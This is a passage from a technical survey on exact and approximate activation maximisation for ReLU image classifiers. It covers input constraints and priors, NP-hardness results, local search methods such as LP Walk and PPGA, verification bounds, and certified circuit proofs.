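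$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{k^2} \right\rfloor \;\le\; \sum_{j \in \text{block}} y_j \;\le\; \left\lceil \frac{N}{k^2} \right\rceil$$

With N = 50 and k = 2, each quarter of the image gets 12 or 13 pixels, and the selected pixels are visibly more scattered.

To test whether the selected pixels are informative, Zhao and colleagues solve the problem for each of the ten digits in turn, letting each digit reuse earlier pixels without counting them again. They then train a new network on only the selected pixels. The table gives the new network's test accuracy with 50 pixels in total. Both this network and the one used to select the pixels had two hidden layers of 20 units.

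| How the pixels were chosen | MNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Exact maximisation, no spreading | 80.5% | 77.2% |
| Exact maximisation, spread over four blocks | 86.6% | 77.9% |
| At random | 77.4% | 77.2% |
| Brightest on average in the training data | 81.3% | 49.6% |
| Largest first-layer weights | 80.7% | 73.8% |
| All 784 pixels | 95.7% | 86.3% |

On MNIST digits, exact maximisation without spreading does no better than choosing the brightest pixels or those with the largest weights. Spreading adds about six percentage points. On clothing, even maximisation with spreading beats random selection by less than one percentage point. So the advantage on digits comes largely from an assumption about where useful pixels lie, combined with the network's ranking of them.

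That assumption can also be wrong. With 100 digit pixels, going from four blocks to nine lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 89.3%. Zhao and colleagues point out that nine blocks force some pixels into the upper right and lower left corners, which MNIST digits rarely occupy.

They also hope that spreading will compensate for errors in the network, such as giving a small area too much importance. That is sensible for selecting pixels, but someone studying a unit wants the picture to show such errors.

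Both papers maximise class outputs. Fischetti and Jo maximised hidden units, but let every pixel vary freely between 0 and 1. The two approaches are easy to combine by keeping the ink or pixel limit, maximising the hidden unit's pre-activation and dropping the later layers. There may be published work that does this. The good recognition of a sparse "1" is no evidence that a sparse maximiser of a hidden unit would be readable, because a hidden unit, unlike a class output, may have no known meaning to compare the picture with.

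### A fixed length

An L2 limit bounds the sum of the squared pixel values:

$$\sum_j x_j^2 \le \rho^2$$

Without separate pixel limits, the picture then shows the sizes of the effective weights, as in the 2009 experiments. Negative weights are visible only if pixel values can be negative and zero is displayed as mid-grey. If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, all the pixels with negative weights turn black again.

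The constraint is quadratic, so this is no longer a mixed integer linear program. It is still convex once the binary variables are fixed, and Gurobi can solve such problems to proven optimality, though each step of the search usually takes longer. Requiring the length to equal ρ exactly would lose this convexity, because the surface of a sphere isn't convex. The inequality normally gives the same image, since a longer image can activate most units more. First-layer ranges are easy to compute under this limit. Without pixel limits, they run from b − ρ‖w‖ to b + ρ‖w‖.

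### Staying close to real images

Another approach starts from a real digit x̄ and allows each pixel to change by at most ε:

$$\bar{x}_j - \varepsilon \;\le\; x_j \;\le\; \bar{x}_j + \varepsilon, \qquad 0 \le x_j \le 1$$

Keeping each pixel within ε of its value in a starting digit narrows the pixel ranges without adding variables, which makes the problem easier. With a small ε, the result is sure to be readable, but only because the starting digit was. The unit determines only the change, which follows the same sign rule as before, so the difference between the two images is faint speckle. One should display that difference separately.

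The network may also misclassify an image that still looks like a "3". Zhao and colleagues use this constraint to find the smallest ε at which a randomly chosen wrong digit scores at least as high as the right one. For their network with two layers of 20 units and all 784 inputs, this ε averaged 0.10 over 100 test images.

A more informative version limits the total change instead of the change per pixel. It needs one extra continuous variable per pixel to measure the absolute change. The solver then adds or removes ink at the pixels that matter most, so this version also shows where ink suppresses the unit.

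One can also allow the solver to erase ink but not to add any:

$$0 \le x_j \le \bar{x}_j$$

Every background pixel is then fixed at zero, which removes the dead pixels. The maximiser consists of the parts of the digit that raise the activation. On a photograph of a bird on a branch, the same constraint could show which of the two a neuron responded to. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, do something similar for class outputs using gradients. They mix a real input x with an uninformative one, b, by means of a mask λ:

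$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x + (1 - \lambda)\, b$$

Here x and b are fixed, so the mixture is linear in the mask and can be encoded in a mixed integer program. When b is black, the mixture is exactly the erase-only constraint. They also penalise large masks and link neighbouring mask values, on the grounds that a single pixel means little without its surroundings. Without such a link, an exact erase-only search may leave strokes full of holes.

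To avoid depending on one starting image, one can allow every weighted average of the training images, a set known as their convex hull:

$$x = \sum_n \alpha_n \bar{x}_n, \qquad \alpha_n \ge 0, \qquad \sum_n \alpha_n = 1$$

These constraints are linear and need no binary variables, but the full MNIST training set would add 60,000 continuous variables, one per image, so using a sample of the images is more practical. The constraints remove two sources of speckle by keeping pixels black if they are black in every training image and keeping pixels equal to each other if they are equal in every training image.

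For a first-layer unit, the maximiser is the training image that activates it most, which can be found without a solver. For a deeper unit in the 8-8-8 network, counting constraints as before shows that some maximiser mixes at most nine images, because at most eight independent thresholds can hold. Such a mixture may look like several digits printed on top of each other, but the list of images and their shares is easy to read.

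The convex hull is a trust region, a set of inputs on which the network should behave much as it does on its training data. Another trust region, which requires less computation, keeps only the 86 directions in which Melamed and colleagues found 90% of MNIST's variance. Each image is the mean plus a weighted sum of those directions, with each coefficient limited to its range in the training data, so the formulation needs 86 continuous variables. This restriction also removes the influence of the network's leftover random weights in the other directions.

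Neither Kronqvist and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues test the hull or the 86 directions. The claims here follow from the constraints, and we don't yet know how readable the pictures would be.

### Joining an image generator to the network

A generator is a network that turns a short list of numbers, called the code, into an image. Nguyen and colleagues describe a method whose generator turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image that resembles a photograph. A gradient search changes the code instead of the pixels until the image strongly activates the chosen unit. They judge that this method gives the most natural colours and the most realistic overall structure of the methods they compare.

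If the generator uses only weighted sums and ReLUs, an exact search can do the same. The generator's output becomes the target network's input, and the two form one longer ReLU network:

$$\text{maximise } g(G(c)) \quad \text{over codes } c \text{ in a box}$$

Each ReLU in the generator needs a binary variable unless it is stable. Maximising a third-layer unit of the 8-8-8 network takes 16 binary variables, and a generator with one hidden layer of 50 ReLUs can add as many as 50 more. The greater depth also widens the pre-activation ranges, so the problem is likely to be considerably harder.

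Image generators often end in a sigmoid or tanh, which have no exact encoding. Clipping the output to between 0 and 1 is piecewise linear, but it takes two ReLUs per pixel, or up to 1,568 more binary variables. A linear output with the constraints 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 needs no extra binary variables, but it excludes every code that produces a pixel outside that range.

The proof then shows that no image this generator can make activates the unit more than the one found. That image may depend as much on the generator as on the unit. In the two-input network, the maximiser would be (1, 0) for a generator that can only produce inputs with x₂ = 1 − x₁, and (1, 1) for one that can only produce inputs with x₂ = x₁.

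### Priors in gradient-based pictures

People who search by gradient face the same problem and have worked on it much more. They call their restrictions priors, because they express what an image should look like before anyone looks at the unit's activation. Nguyen and colleagues' survey lists blurring, penalties on extreme pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels, and random shifts, rotations and changes of scale.

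These methods are still in use. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, visualise directions in the activations of ResNet50, a photo classifier. They note that plain maximisation often produces fine-grained artefacts, so they randomly rotate, scale and crop the image after each step. *SALVE* combines an L2 penalty with a penalty on total variation, the summed difference between neighbouring pixels. It also pads the image, shifts it by a few pixels, and scales and rotates it at random.

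In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) use a prior based on the Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). They fix the magnitudes and optimise only the phases, so the search cannot fill the image with fine speckle. They maximise the summed activation of the six neurons that contribute most to a prediction.

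Most of these priors have a counterpart that an exact solver can handle:

| Prior | Exact counterpart | Extra cost for a 28 by 28 image |
|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty | the same quadratic penalty | a quadratic objective |
| Total variation | limit on summed absolute differences between neighbours | 1,512 continuous variables |
| Random shifts | average pre-activation over K shifted copies | K sets of ReLU variables |
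| Fixed Fourier magnitudes | upper limits on the strength of each wave | linear constraints only |
| Learned generator | generator joined to the network | up to one binary variable per generator ReLU |

Total variation looks the most promising for small digit classifiers, because it adds no binary variables and limits speckle directly. A lone white pixel on black has a total variation of 4, while a solid 10 by 10 white square has 40, or 0.4 per pixel, so a tight limit leads to patches instead of specks. Averaging over nine shifted copies of the input, one for each position in a 3 by 3 grid, raises the number of binary variables for a third-layer unit of the 8-8-8 network from 16 to 144. The Fourier version is only approximate, because fixing a magnitude exactly isn't a convex constraint. But linear constraints can cap the two numbers that determine each wave's strength and position, because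 both are weighted sums of the pixels.

Gradient methods usually subtract a penalty from the activation, while the exact versions above mostly impose a limit, and the choice can change the result. Suppose that, in the two-input network, we subtract λ(x₁ + x₂) from g instead of limiting the ink. The penalised value is −0.5 at (0, 0), 0.5 − λ at (1, 0) and 1.5 − 2λ at (1, 1). The best input is (1, 1) if λ is below 1 and (0, 0) if λ is above 1. The input (1, 0) is the maximiser for every ink limit between 1 and 5/3, but with a penalty it only ties for best, at λ = 1, so a researcher who tried many penalties could easily miss it.

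Nguyen and colleagues observe that a gradient-generated picture for "bell pepper" often contains several scattered pieces of pepper instead of a whole one. Either the network learned only local details such as shiny green skin, or a search that changes pixels one by one adds another piece more easily than it arranges a whole pepper. An exact search that proved optimality over the same input set would rule out the second explanation, though only for a network small enough to solve.

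### The price of a readable picture

Every restriction makes the picture more readable by adding one of the researcher's assumptions about the inputs: that digits use little ink, that neighbouring pixels tend to match, or that a good image resembles the training data. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a powerful prior makes it unclear whether a visible feature comes from the prior, the network or both. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) similarly warns that hand-designed restrictions "may introduce external biases". It also criticises using text-prompted diffusion models to produce natural-looking images, because turning an image into a prompt loses information.

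Images found with a strong prior can still reflect what the network has learned. Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs with swapped colour channels, and the pictures from their generator showed the swapped colours. They also searched for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches without birds. When they then removed the bird from a real photograph, the network's caption still mentioned one. Readable pictures like these are useful because they suggest a specific test on real images.

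Leaving every pixel free between 0 and 1 is also an assumption. In the probabilistic terms that Nguyen and colleagues use, a search without a prior treats all images as equally likely, and almost all of those images are noise. Since every search assumes something about the inputs, the best one can do is show how the assumptions affect the result.

One way to measure the effect of a restriction is to record three numbers for each unit: the maximum over the full pixel range, the maximum over the restricted set, and the highest value that any training image reaches. If the restricted maximum is close to the full one, the readable image activates the unit almost as strongly as any input can. A large gap means that the unit responds far more strongly to something the restriction excludes. In the two-input network, an ink limit of 1.5 lowers the maximum from 1.5 to 0.5, so an excluded input activates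 the unit much more strongly than (1, 0) does.

### Listing several maximisers

A unit may respond strongly to several different inputs. Nguyen and colleagues mention a face-detecting unit that responded to both human and lion faces. A single image can't show this variety, and gradient searches from different random starts often end at similar images. To get more varied results, researchers start the search from the averages of different clusters of training images, add noise, reward distance from an earlier image, or activate a second unit at the same time.

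An exact solver can instead exclude what it has already found and solve again. Nearly all of a maximiser's pixels are exactly 0 or 1 when the only limits are the pixel ranges, so the distance from it is linear. For an earlier maximiser x*, the new constraint is

$$\sum_{j:\, x_j^* = 0} x_j \;+\; \sum_{j:\, x_j^* = 1} (1 - x_j) \;\ge\; D$$

with the few grey pixels left out. It needs no extra variables. In the two-input network, the first maximiser is (1, 1), and the constraint becomes x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 − D. With D = 0.1 the solver returns (1, 0.9), which is just the edge of the same peak. Only when D exceeds 1/3 does it return (1, 0).

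On images, the solver can also meet a distance requirement by changing pixels that barely affect the neuron. In the earlier example where half of the pixels had effective weights of only ±0.01, reversing all 392 of them lowered the pre-activation by about 2%. The solver could therefore satisfy a required distance of 392 by changing only those pixels. The second image would look very different from the first but activate the neuron through the same pixels. An ink limit reduces this problem. If the limit is on the number of pixels, one can also require the new image to reuse only a few of the old ones.

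It is also possible to exclude the pattern of active and inactive hidden units. If z* is the pattern at the earlier maximiser, then

$$\sum_{i:\, z_i^* = 1} (1 - z_i) \;+\; \sum_{i:\, z_i^* = 0} z_i \;\ge\; d$$

requires at least d units to change. With d = 1 this may achieve nothing. At (1, 1), z₂ can be either 0 or 1. If the solver returned the pattern (1, 0), excluding it lets the solver return the same input with the pattern (1, 1), and the third solve is the first to find (1, 0). Setting d = 2 finds it on the second solve. In larger networks, patterns that differ in one unit often belong to neighbouring linear regions with almost identical maximisers, so d should be larger there too.

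Each added constraint shrinks the input set, so the maximum cannot rise from one solve to the next. It is sensible to stop when the maximum drops below the highest activation that a real image produces, or below zero. The solver has then proven that every input above that level either lies within the excluded distance of a maximiser already found or has nearly the same pattern of active units as one. Nguyen and colleagues' objection to the gradient versions still applies, because someone has to decide how different two images must be and how to measure the difference.

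## Networks too large to solve exactly

Exact activation maximisation becomes slow at around a hundred ReLUs. Fischetti and Jo needed an hour or more for two of their digit classifiers. The larger one has hidden layers of 50-50-50-20-8-8 units, so a target in the last hidden layer has 178 ReLUs before it, which allow up to 2¹⁷⁸ activation patterns (more than 10⁵³). For networks this large, it is still possible to search for a good input and compute an upper bound on the activation of every other input, but the bound is usually higher than the best activation found.

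### Why the worst case is hard

A cleverer algorithm probably can't remove the problem, because activation maximisation can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to decide whether the variables in a list of clauses, such as "a or not b or c", can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. No known algorithm solves every such puzzle in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the puzzle's size, and most computer scientists think none exists. Problems at least as hard as 3-SAT in this sense are called NP-hard.

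A network with one hidden layer is enough for the encoding. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For the clause above, the unit max(0, b − a − c) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. With m clauses, subtracting the sum of these outputs from m gives the number of true clauses. But setting every input to 0.5 also turns all the clause units off, whether or not the puzzle has a solution. Each input x therefore gets two more units that reward it for being 0 or 1, and the target computes

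$$g = m \sum_{\text{inputs}} \bigl[\max(0,\, 2x - 1) + \max(0,\, 1 - 2x)\bigr] \;+\; m \;-\; \sum_{\text{clauses}} (\text{output of the clause unit})$$

Moving an input to the nearer of 0 and 1, a distance d away, raises the reward by 2md and lowers the clause total by at most md, so at least one maximiser consists only of zeros and ones. With v variables, the maximum is mv + m if the puzzle has a solution and at most mv + m − 1 if it has none. A fast way to compute maxima would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

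*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives the original proof of this kind, for the yes-or-no question of whether any allowed input gives an output in a specified range. To keep each input x near 0 or 1, it requires max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and a small number ε. As printed, this condition doesn't work, because it allows x = 0.5, where the expression is zero. The conclusion is still correct, as the construction above shows. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) contains a similar proof, in which the maximum over inputs between 0 and 1 is n if the puzzle has a solution and at most n − 1 otherwise.

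Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) later proved, in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, that verification with one hidden layer and one output stays hard for every input set that contains an open set, so shrinking the input set to a tiny box around one image does not remove the difficulty.

Even approximating the maximum is hard in the worst case. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) reports that doing so within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. An algorithm that always reached even 1% of the maximum activation could distinguish units that never fire from units that do, which is already a hard problem.

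Having few inputs helps if the network is shallow. With d inputs and at most n units in each of k hidden layers, the number of linear regions grows no faster than n to the power kd. For example, with two inputs and one layer of 1,000 ReLUs, each unit's threshold is a line, and 1,000 lines divide the plane into at most 500,501 regions. One could solve a linear program for each region. With 784 pixels as inputs, the bound is too large to be useful.

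The problem can be hard even for a deep network with a single input. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove that verification is NP-complete for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and four ReLUs per layer. They encode the true-or-false values of a puzzle as the digits of one number, written in base 4 using only 1 and 3, and successive layers extract the digits one at a time. With one ReLU per layer, the problem takes polynomial time. The cases of two and three ReLUs per layer remain open.

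All of these results concern worst cases, and a trained digit classifier may be much easier than a network built to encode a puzzle. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs and five inputs, and found that their algorithm could ignore many of the ReLUs. But hard networks aren't limited to rare combinations of weights. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that adding random noise to the weights doesn't make exact verification easy in general, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in the class NP, which includes 3-SAT.

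### Searching one region at a time

For networks that take too long to solve, Fischetti and Jo recommend heuristics based on a restricted version of the same program. One they mention, local branching, starts from a known input and lets only a limited number of the z variables change. This is the reverse of the constraint in the previous section, which forced the solver towards a different activation pattern.

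Other methods restrict the program further. In *Optimizing Objective Functions from Trained ReLU Neural Networks via Sampling*, Perakis and Tsiourvas (2022) run a random input through the network and fix every z to its value for that input. They then solve a linear program to find the best input in the linear region containing that input. They repeat this with new random inputs and keep the best result.

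The probability that this method finds the true maximum approaches 1 as the number of samples grows, but the number needed may be impractically large. If the regions that contain a maximiser fill a fraction p of the input set, N samples miss all of them with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. In the two-input network, where g = 4h₁ + h₂ − 0.5, p is 1/8, so 20 samples succeed with a probability of 93%. If p were one in a million, a 95% chance of success would require solving about three million linear programs.

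Their enhanced version also searches nearby regions. The best input in a region often lies on its boundary, where some ReLUs have a pre-activation of exactly zero. The method frees the z variables of those ReLUs, keeps the others fixed, and solves a small mixed integer program over all the regions that meet at that point. If this finds a better input, the method repeats the step from there. At (0.75, 0.75) in the two-input network, both hidden units are at their thresholds, so one step reaches the maximiser (1, 1). At (1, 0), neither unit is at its threshold, so the search stops at that local maximum and needs another random start.

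Perakis and Tsiourvas tested both versions on networks with one or two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs and random weights. The table compares them with Fischetti and Jo's improved model on the two-layer networks. Every method had one hour, and the values are the highest outputs found.

| Inputs | Sampling | Enhanced sampling | Mixed integer program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.336 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 100 | 1.463 | 1.846 | 1.769 |
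| 500 | 3.858 | 5.034 | 4.771 |
| 1,000 | 6.179 | 7.495 | 5.971 |

For networks with 1,000 inputs, the enhanced search found an output 26% higher than the solver did. The differences were small for networks with one hidden layer. Some of the other formulations returned no input within the hour. Giving the solver any starting input would prevent this.

A better starting input helped more. When the solver started from the best result of 1,000 sampled linear programs, the output it found on the 1,000-input network rose from 5.971 to 6.923. On the 10-input network, however, the result was lower than before (0.337).

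Solving even small mixed integer programs takes time, so Tong, Cai and Serra proposed a faster walk in 2024 that uses only linear programs. Tong, Zhu and colleagues call it LP Walk in *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (2025). It finds the best input in the current region, moves slightly past it in the same direction to enter another region, and solves a new linear program there. It stops when the next region offers no improvement.

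On the earlier one-pixel network, where g = max(0, x) − 3·max(0, x − 0.4), LP Walk starts at x = 0.2 and its first linear program moves to x = 0.4. The walk then steps to 0.41, but the second linear program returns to 0.4, the true maximum, so the walk stops there. A single step of LP Walk can't reach a higher value than a step of the enhanced search from the same input, but it takes less computation. Tong and colleagues report that LP Walk did better in the 2024 tests on networks with more inputs, layers and units.

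### The comparison of December 2025

On very large networks, solving even one linear program per step is slow. Tong and colleagues therefore returned to gradient ascent, with changes that suit piecewise linear functions. Their method, perturbed projected gradient ascent (PPGA), projects the input back onto the input set after each gradient step, which for pixels means clipping values to between 0 and 1. When several steps in a row bring little improvement, it adds random noise to the best input found so far and continues from there.

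A second version also adapts the step size to the linear regions. It calculates how far the input can move along the gradient before some ReLU reaches its threshold. If the planned step is short compared with that distance, the method lengthens it to cross several regions. For example, if the gradient has length 0.01, the nearest threshold is 0.02 away, and the planned step is 0.001, the method takes a step of length 2, enough to cross about 100 regions if each is 0.02 wide. Lengthening the step matters in deep networks, where gradients can become very small.

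They compared these two versions with plain projected gradient ascent and LP Walk on networks with:

- 10, 100 or 1,000 inputs
- 2, 4, 6 or 8 hidden layers
- 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ReLUs per layer

This gives 36 configurations, with 20 networks each. Every method had two hours per network on a single processor core. LP Walk did best in the three combinations with the smallest depth and width, and its relative performance improved with more time. The region-adapted version of PPGA did best on networks with six or eight layers. It clearly beat ordinary PPGA at 100 and 1,000 inputs, but matched it at 10 inputs and did worse with two layers. Both versions did better overall than plain gradient ascent, although ordinary PPGA's advantage shrank at a width of 10,000.

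The advantage of the region-adapted version may partly reflect how the methods were tuned. Each gradient method and configuration was tested with 45 settings on five extra networks for five minutes each, a total of almost 19 hours outside the two-hour runs. The largest learning rate in these trials was 5. In a separate case study on a network with 1,000 inputs and six layers of 1,000 ReLUs, ordinary PPGA converged poorly at rates of 5 and 50. Higher rates might therefore have closed some of the gap on deep networks. The region-adapted version was much less sensitive to the learning rate.

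The comparison also doesn't show how close any method came to the true maximum, because it ranks the four methods only against the best result any of them found. Tong and colleagues did not rerun the exact solver or Perakis and Tsiourvas's search, but relied on earlier tests of LP Walk against both.

A bigger concern for anyone studying learned features is that the networks were untrained. Tong and colleagues used the random initial weights, as earlier work had done, and argue that random functions make the results more representative. That may be reasonable for optimisation in general, but training changes the weights, and therefore the linear regions and gradients. Width also matters, because the gradient is zero when every ReLU in a layer is off. In a network with independent random weights, equally likely to be positive or negative, this happens for about one input in 256 if the layer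 has eight ReLUs, and one in 2¹⁰⁰ if it has 100. Success on wide random networks is therefore weak evidence about a trained 8-8-8 classifier, where Fischetti and Jo's gradient search often found no positive activation.

*Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence on trained networks. It compares three gradient-based methods with exact maxima. L-BFGS, which also estimates how the gradient changes, came closest, but the gap between approximate and exact values could be substantial. Each gradient method had a median run time of less than half a second. The networks had at most 300 ReLUs, so it is still unknown whether the gap grows with network size.

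### Recovering part of the guarantee

A local search gives only a lower bound on the maximum activation, so an upper bound has to come from another method. If the best input found has an activation of 12 and the upper bound is 20, that input reaches at least 60% of the maximum. Since approximation is NP-hard, no fast method can guarantee a good percentage for every network, but the bounds for a particular neuron may still be close.

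The simplest way to bound the maximum is to stop an exact solver early. Another is to use a verifier, a program that proves statements about every input in a set. Strong and colleagues describe how to turn a verifier into an optimiser by bisection. If the maximum lies between 0 and 10, the verifier checks whether any input produces an activation above 5. If it finds one, that input's activation becomes the new lower bound, and if it proves there is none, the upper bound drops to 5. Seventeen such checks narrow the range to less than 0.0001. If the verifier runs out of time on a check, the range reached so far is still valid.

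When even one verifier question takes too long, a single backward pass gives a rougher bound. Starting from the target, one replaces each ReLU with a straight line from the triangle relaxation, an upper line where its output raises the target and a lower line where it reduces the target. The result is an affine function of the pixels that is never below g:

$$g(x) \;\le\; d + \sum_j c_j x_j \;\le\; d + \sum_j \max(0, c_j)$$

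The second inequality holds because each pixel lies between 0 and 1. For the two-input network, the affine function is 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, which gives the same upper bound of 2.0 as the solver's first linear program. The best input found, (1, 1), gives an activation of 1.5, so the maximum lies between 1.5 and 2.0.

Strong and colleagues also built an optimiser into the verifier Marabou and compared it with bisection and with MIPVerify, which uses mixed integer programs. Each run had a limit of two hours on one processor. The table shows three of their four sets of problems and, for each set, the result of the solver that finished the most problems.

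| Problem | Inputs | ReLUs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted distance from a runway's centre line | 128 pixels | 32 to 128 | 180 of 180 |
| Largest difference between two collision-avoidance scores | 5 | 300 | 97 of 180 |
| Smallest pixel change that makes a digit look like a chosen wrong one to the network | 784 pixels | 100 to 800 | 61 of 200 |

The runway problems are the closest to activation maximisation, and MIPVerify solved them in an average of 17.5 seconds. But each pixel could differ from its value in a real image by at most 0.08 in the runway problems and 0.05 in the digit problems, rather than range freely between 0 and 1.

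Limiting how far each pixel can move from a starting image makes the bounds much tighter. Suppose a first-layer unit has no bias and 784 weights, half of them 1/28 and half −1/28. Over all images, its pre-activation ranges from −14 to 14, and the triangle relaxation allows an output of 7 where the true output is 0. If each pixel can move by at most 0.05, the pre-activation changes by at most 1.4. The unit is then stable whenever its pre-activation at the starting image is more than 1.4 from zero. Otherwise, the relaxation's error is at most 0.7, and much smaller errors reach later layers.

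Large network sizes in verification papers therefore don't necessarily carry over to searches over the full pixel range. Strong and colleagues note that approximate verifiers could often handle networks with hundreds of thousands of units when checking small changes to a single image. The same tools can produce a valid upper bound over the full range, but it may be so high that it is almost useless.

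### Choosing a method

Whether an exact solve is practical depends mostly on the number of unstable ReLUs before the target, counted after computing their ranges over the chosen input set. With up to about 100, an exact solve is worth trying, with a one-hour time limit and the best input from a quick gradient search as its starting point. More may be manageable if the network has only one or two hidden layers or the ink limit is tight.

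For networks too large to solve exactly, up to several thousand ReLUs, local search with an upper bound is the better choice. LP Walk suits shallow, narrow networks, while gradient ascent with noisy restarts suits deep or wide ones. After gradient ascent, it makes sense to fix the final activation pattern and solve one linear program, since gradient steps may stop before reaching the best input with that pattern. Both the upper bound and the best activation found, which is a lower bound, should be reported. If the upper bound is many times the lower bound, using a smaller input set will often narrow the gap, but the result then applies only to that set.

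For larger networks, and those with attention or other parts that aren't piecewise linear, plain gradient ascent from many starting points is usually the only practical option. It can't prove that no stronger input exists. But finding one input that activates the unit more than every training image does is enough to show that such inputs exist, and running it through the network confirms its activation.

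## What a maximum proves about a neuron and what it leaves open

Solving the program for a unit gives its maximum pre-activation and an image that reaches it. No image in the input set can exceed this maximum, so further proofs can use it as a bound. The image is a single point in that set, and concluding from it that the unit detects a particular feature requires several assumptions that the solver does not check.

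### Units that never switch

The maximum and minimum of g show whether a unit is stable, meaning always inactive or always active over the input set. Serra and colleagues, who delete such units from digit classifiers, prove that the smaller network gives exactly the same output as the original for every allowed input. They call this lossless compression. Besides units that never fire, they can delete an always-active unit if its weights are a combination of those of other always-active units in its layer. For example, suppose three units have the pre-activations x₁ + 1, x₂ + 1 and x₁ + x₂ + 0.5, with both inputs between 0 and 1. All three are always positive, so

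$$h_3 = h_1 + h_2 - 1.5$$

If h₃ has a weight of 2 into some unit of the next layer, one can delete h₃, add 2 to the weights of h₁ and h₂ into that unit, and subtract 3 from its bias.

The table gives their averages for networks with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained with different strengths of L1 regularisation.

| L1 weight | Accuracy | Never fire | Always active | Units removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
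| 0 | 98.0% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 98.1% | 29.7 | 29.1 | 14.9% |
| 0.0005 | 97.1% | 61.6 | 93.4 | 30.8% |

With the strongest penalty, 155 of the 200 units never switch, so only the other 45 make the network nonlinear. About 62 units have no informative maximiser. This penalty lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, and the analysis takes about seven minutes per network. Only units that never fire were removed. The always-active units stayed, presumably because their weights were not combinations of one another.

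In the networks trained without a penalty, every unit fires for some allowed image and outputs zero for another. However, the allowed images include every pattern of grey values, so a unit with a positive maximum might still output zero for every real digit. Running the training images through the network would show whether it does.

### Testing what a unit needs

After looking at a maximiser, a researcher may suspect that the unit needs some pattern P, such as a horizontal stroke. One can test this by forbidding P and maximising again. Requiring P and minimising tests the opposite claim, that P is enough to make the unit fire:

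$$\max_{x \in X,\; \text{no } P} g(x) \le 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \text{the unit fires only if } P \text{ is present}$$

$$\min_{x \in X,\; P} g(x) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \text{the unit fires whenever } P \text{ is present}$$

The two-input network, with g = 4·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) + max(0, x₁ − x₂) − 0.5, has its maximiser at (1, 1). That might suggest that the unit needs both inputs. The tests give a different answer:

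| Claim | Constraint added | Result | Claim is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit needs x₂ | x₂ = 0 | maximum 0.5, at (1, 0) | false |
| The unit needs x₁ | x₁ = 0 | maximum −0.5 | true |
| x₁ = 1 is enough | x₁ = 1 | minimum 0, at (1, 0.5) | false |
| An activation above 0.5 needs x₂ above 2/3 | x₂ ≤ 2/3 | maximum 0.5 | true |

We can also find how large x₁ must be for the unit to fire. Minimising x₁ subject to g ≥ 0 gives x₁ = 0.5, so the unit fires only when x₁ is larger than 0.5.

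For images, the difficult part is writing P as constraints. Forbidding ink in one area is easy. To forbid a horizontal stroke anywhere, one could limit every horizontal run of eight pixels to six units of ink. A 28 by 28 image has 588 such runs, so this adds 588 linear constraints but no binary variables. If a viewer still sees a stroke in some of the remaining images, the constraints need tightening.

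Proving the claim that a unit needs P is much more informative than disproving it. If the maximum without P is zero or less, no image without P activates the unit, including any real digit. If the maximum is positive, the claim is false for the full input set, but the counterexample may be speckle that no one would write. The claim could still be true for handwriting, so it makes sense to repeat the test on a smaller input set, such as weighted averages of training images.

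Fischetti and Jo hoped that constraints on the input would help researchers examine what a network has learned, although they applied these constraints to adversarial examples, not hidden units. Their results on class outputs show why claims that a pattern is enough to produce a particular output often fail. Changing two or three well-chosen pixels was often enough to make their classifier mislabel a digit, even though the strokes a person would recognise were still there.

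### Proofs about groups of units

Recent work proves similar statements about circuits, which are parts of a network that supposedly account for some behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit on sample inputs. They fix the activations outside the circuit at constants, often zero, and check whether the output stays close to that of the full network. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require the outputs to stay close for every input z within a small distance of the chosen images:

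$$\| f_C(z) - f_G(z) \| \le \delta$$

Here f_G is the full network, f_C is the circuit with the rest of the network held constant, and δ is a tolerance. The method joins the network and the circuit into one network with a shared input, and a verifier then bounds the difference between their outputs. In effect, this is activation maximisation with that difference as the target.

The procedure starts from the full network, tests removing one component at a time, and keeps each removal the verifier can certify. The components are individual units for MNIST and convolutional filters for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The table compares this with the same procedure using sampled inputs.

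| | MNIST, sampled | MNIST, certified | CIFAR-10, sampled | CIFAR-10, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components in the circuit | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.5 | 19.2 |
| Within tolerance everywhere | 19.2% | 100% | 46.5% | 100% |
| Time | 0.3 s | 612 s | 0.2 s | 2,971 s |

Most circuits that passed the sampled test on MNIST failed on at least one input close to the images used to test them. The certified circuits had only about three more units on average, but took roughly 2,000 times longer to find.

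Fixing the outside activations at zero is also arbitrary, because the network may never produce those values together. Hadad and colleagues therefore run a second test, which lets the outside activations take any values they reach on inputs in a chosen region. On MNIST, only 58% of circuits found with zeros and 56% of those found with average activations passed. All the circuits certified for this test passed, and they had 17 units instead of 19 or 20.

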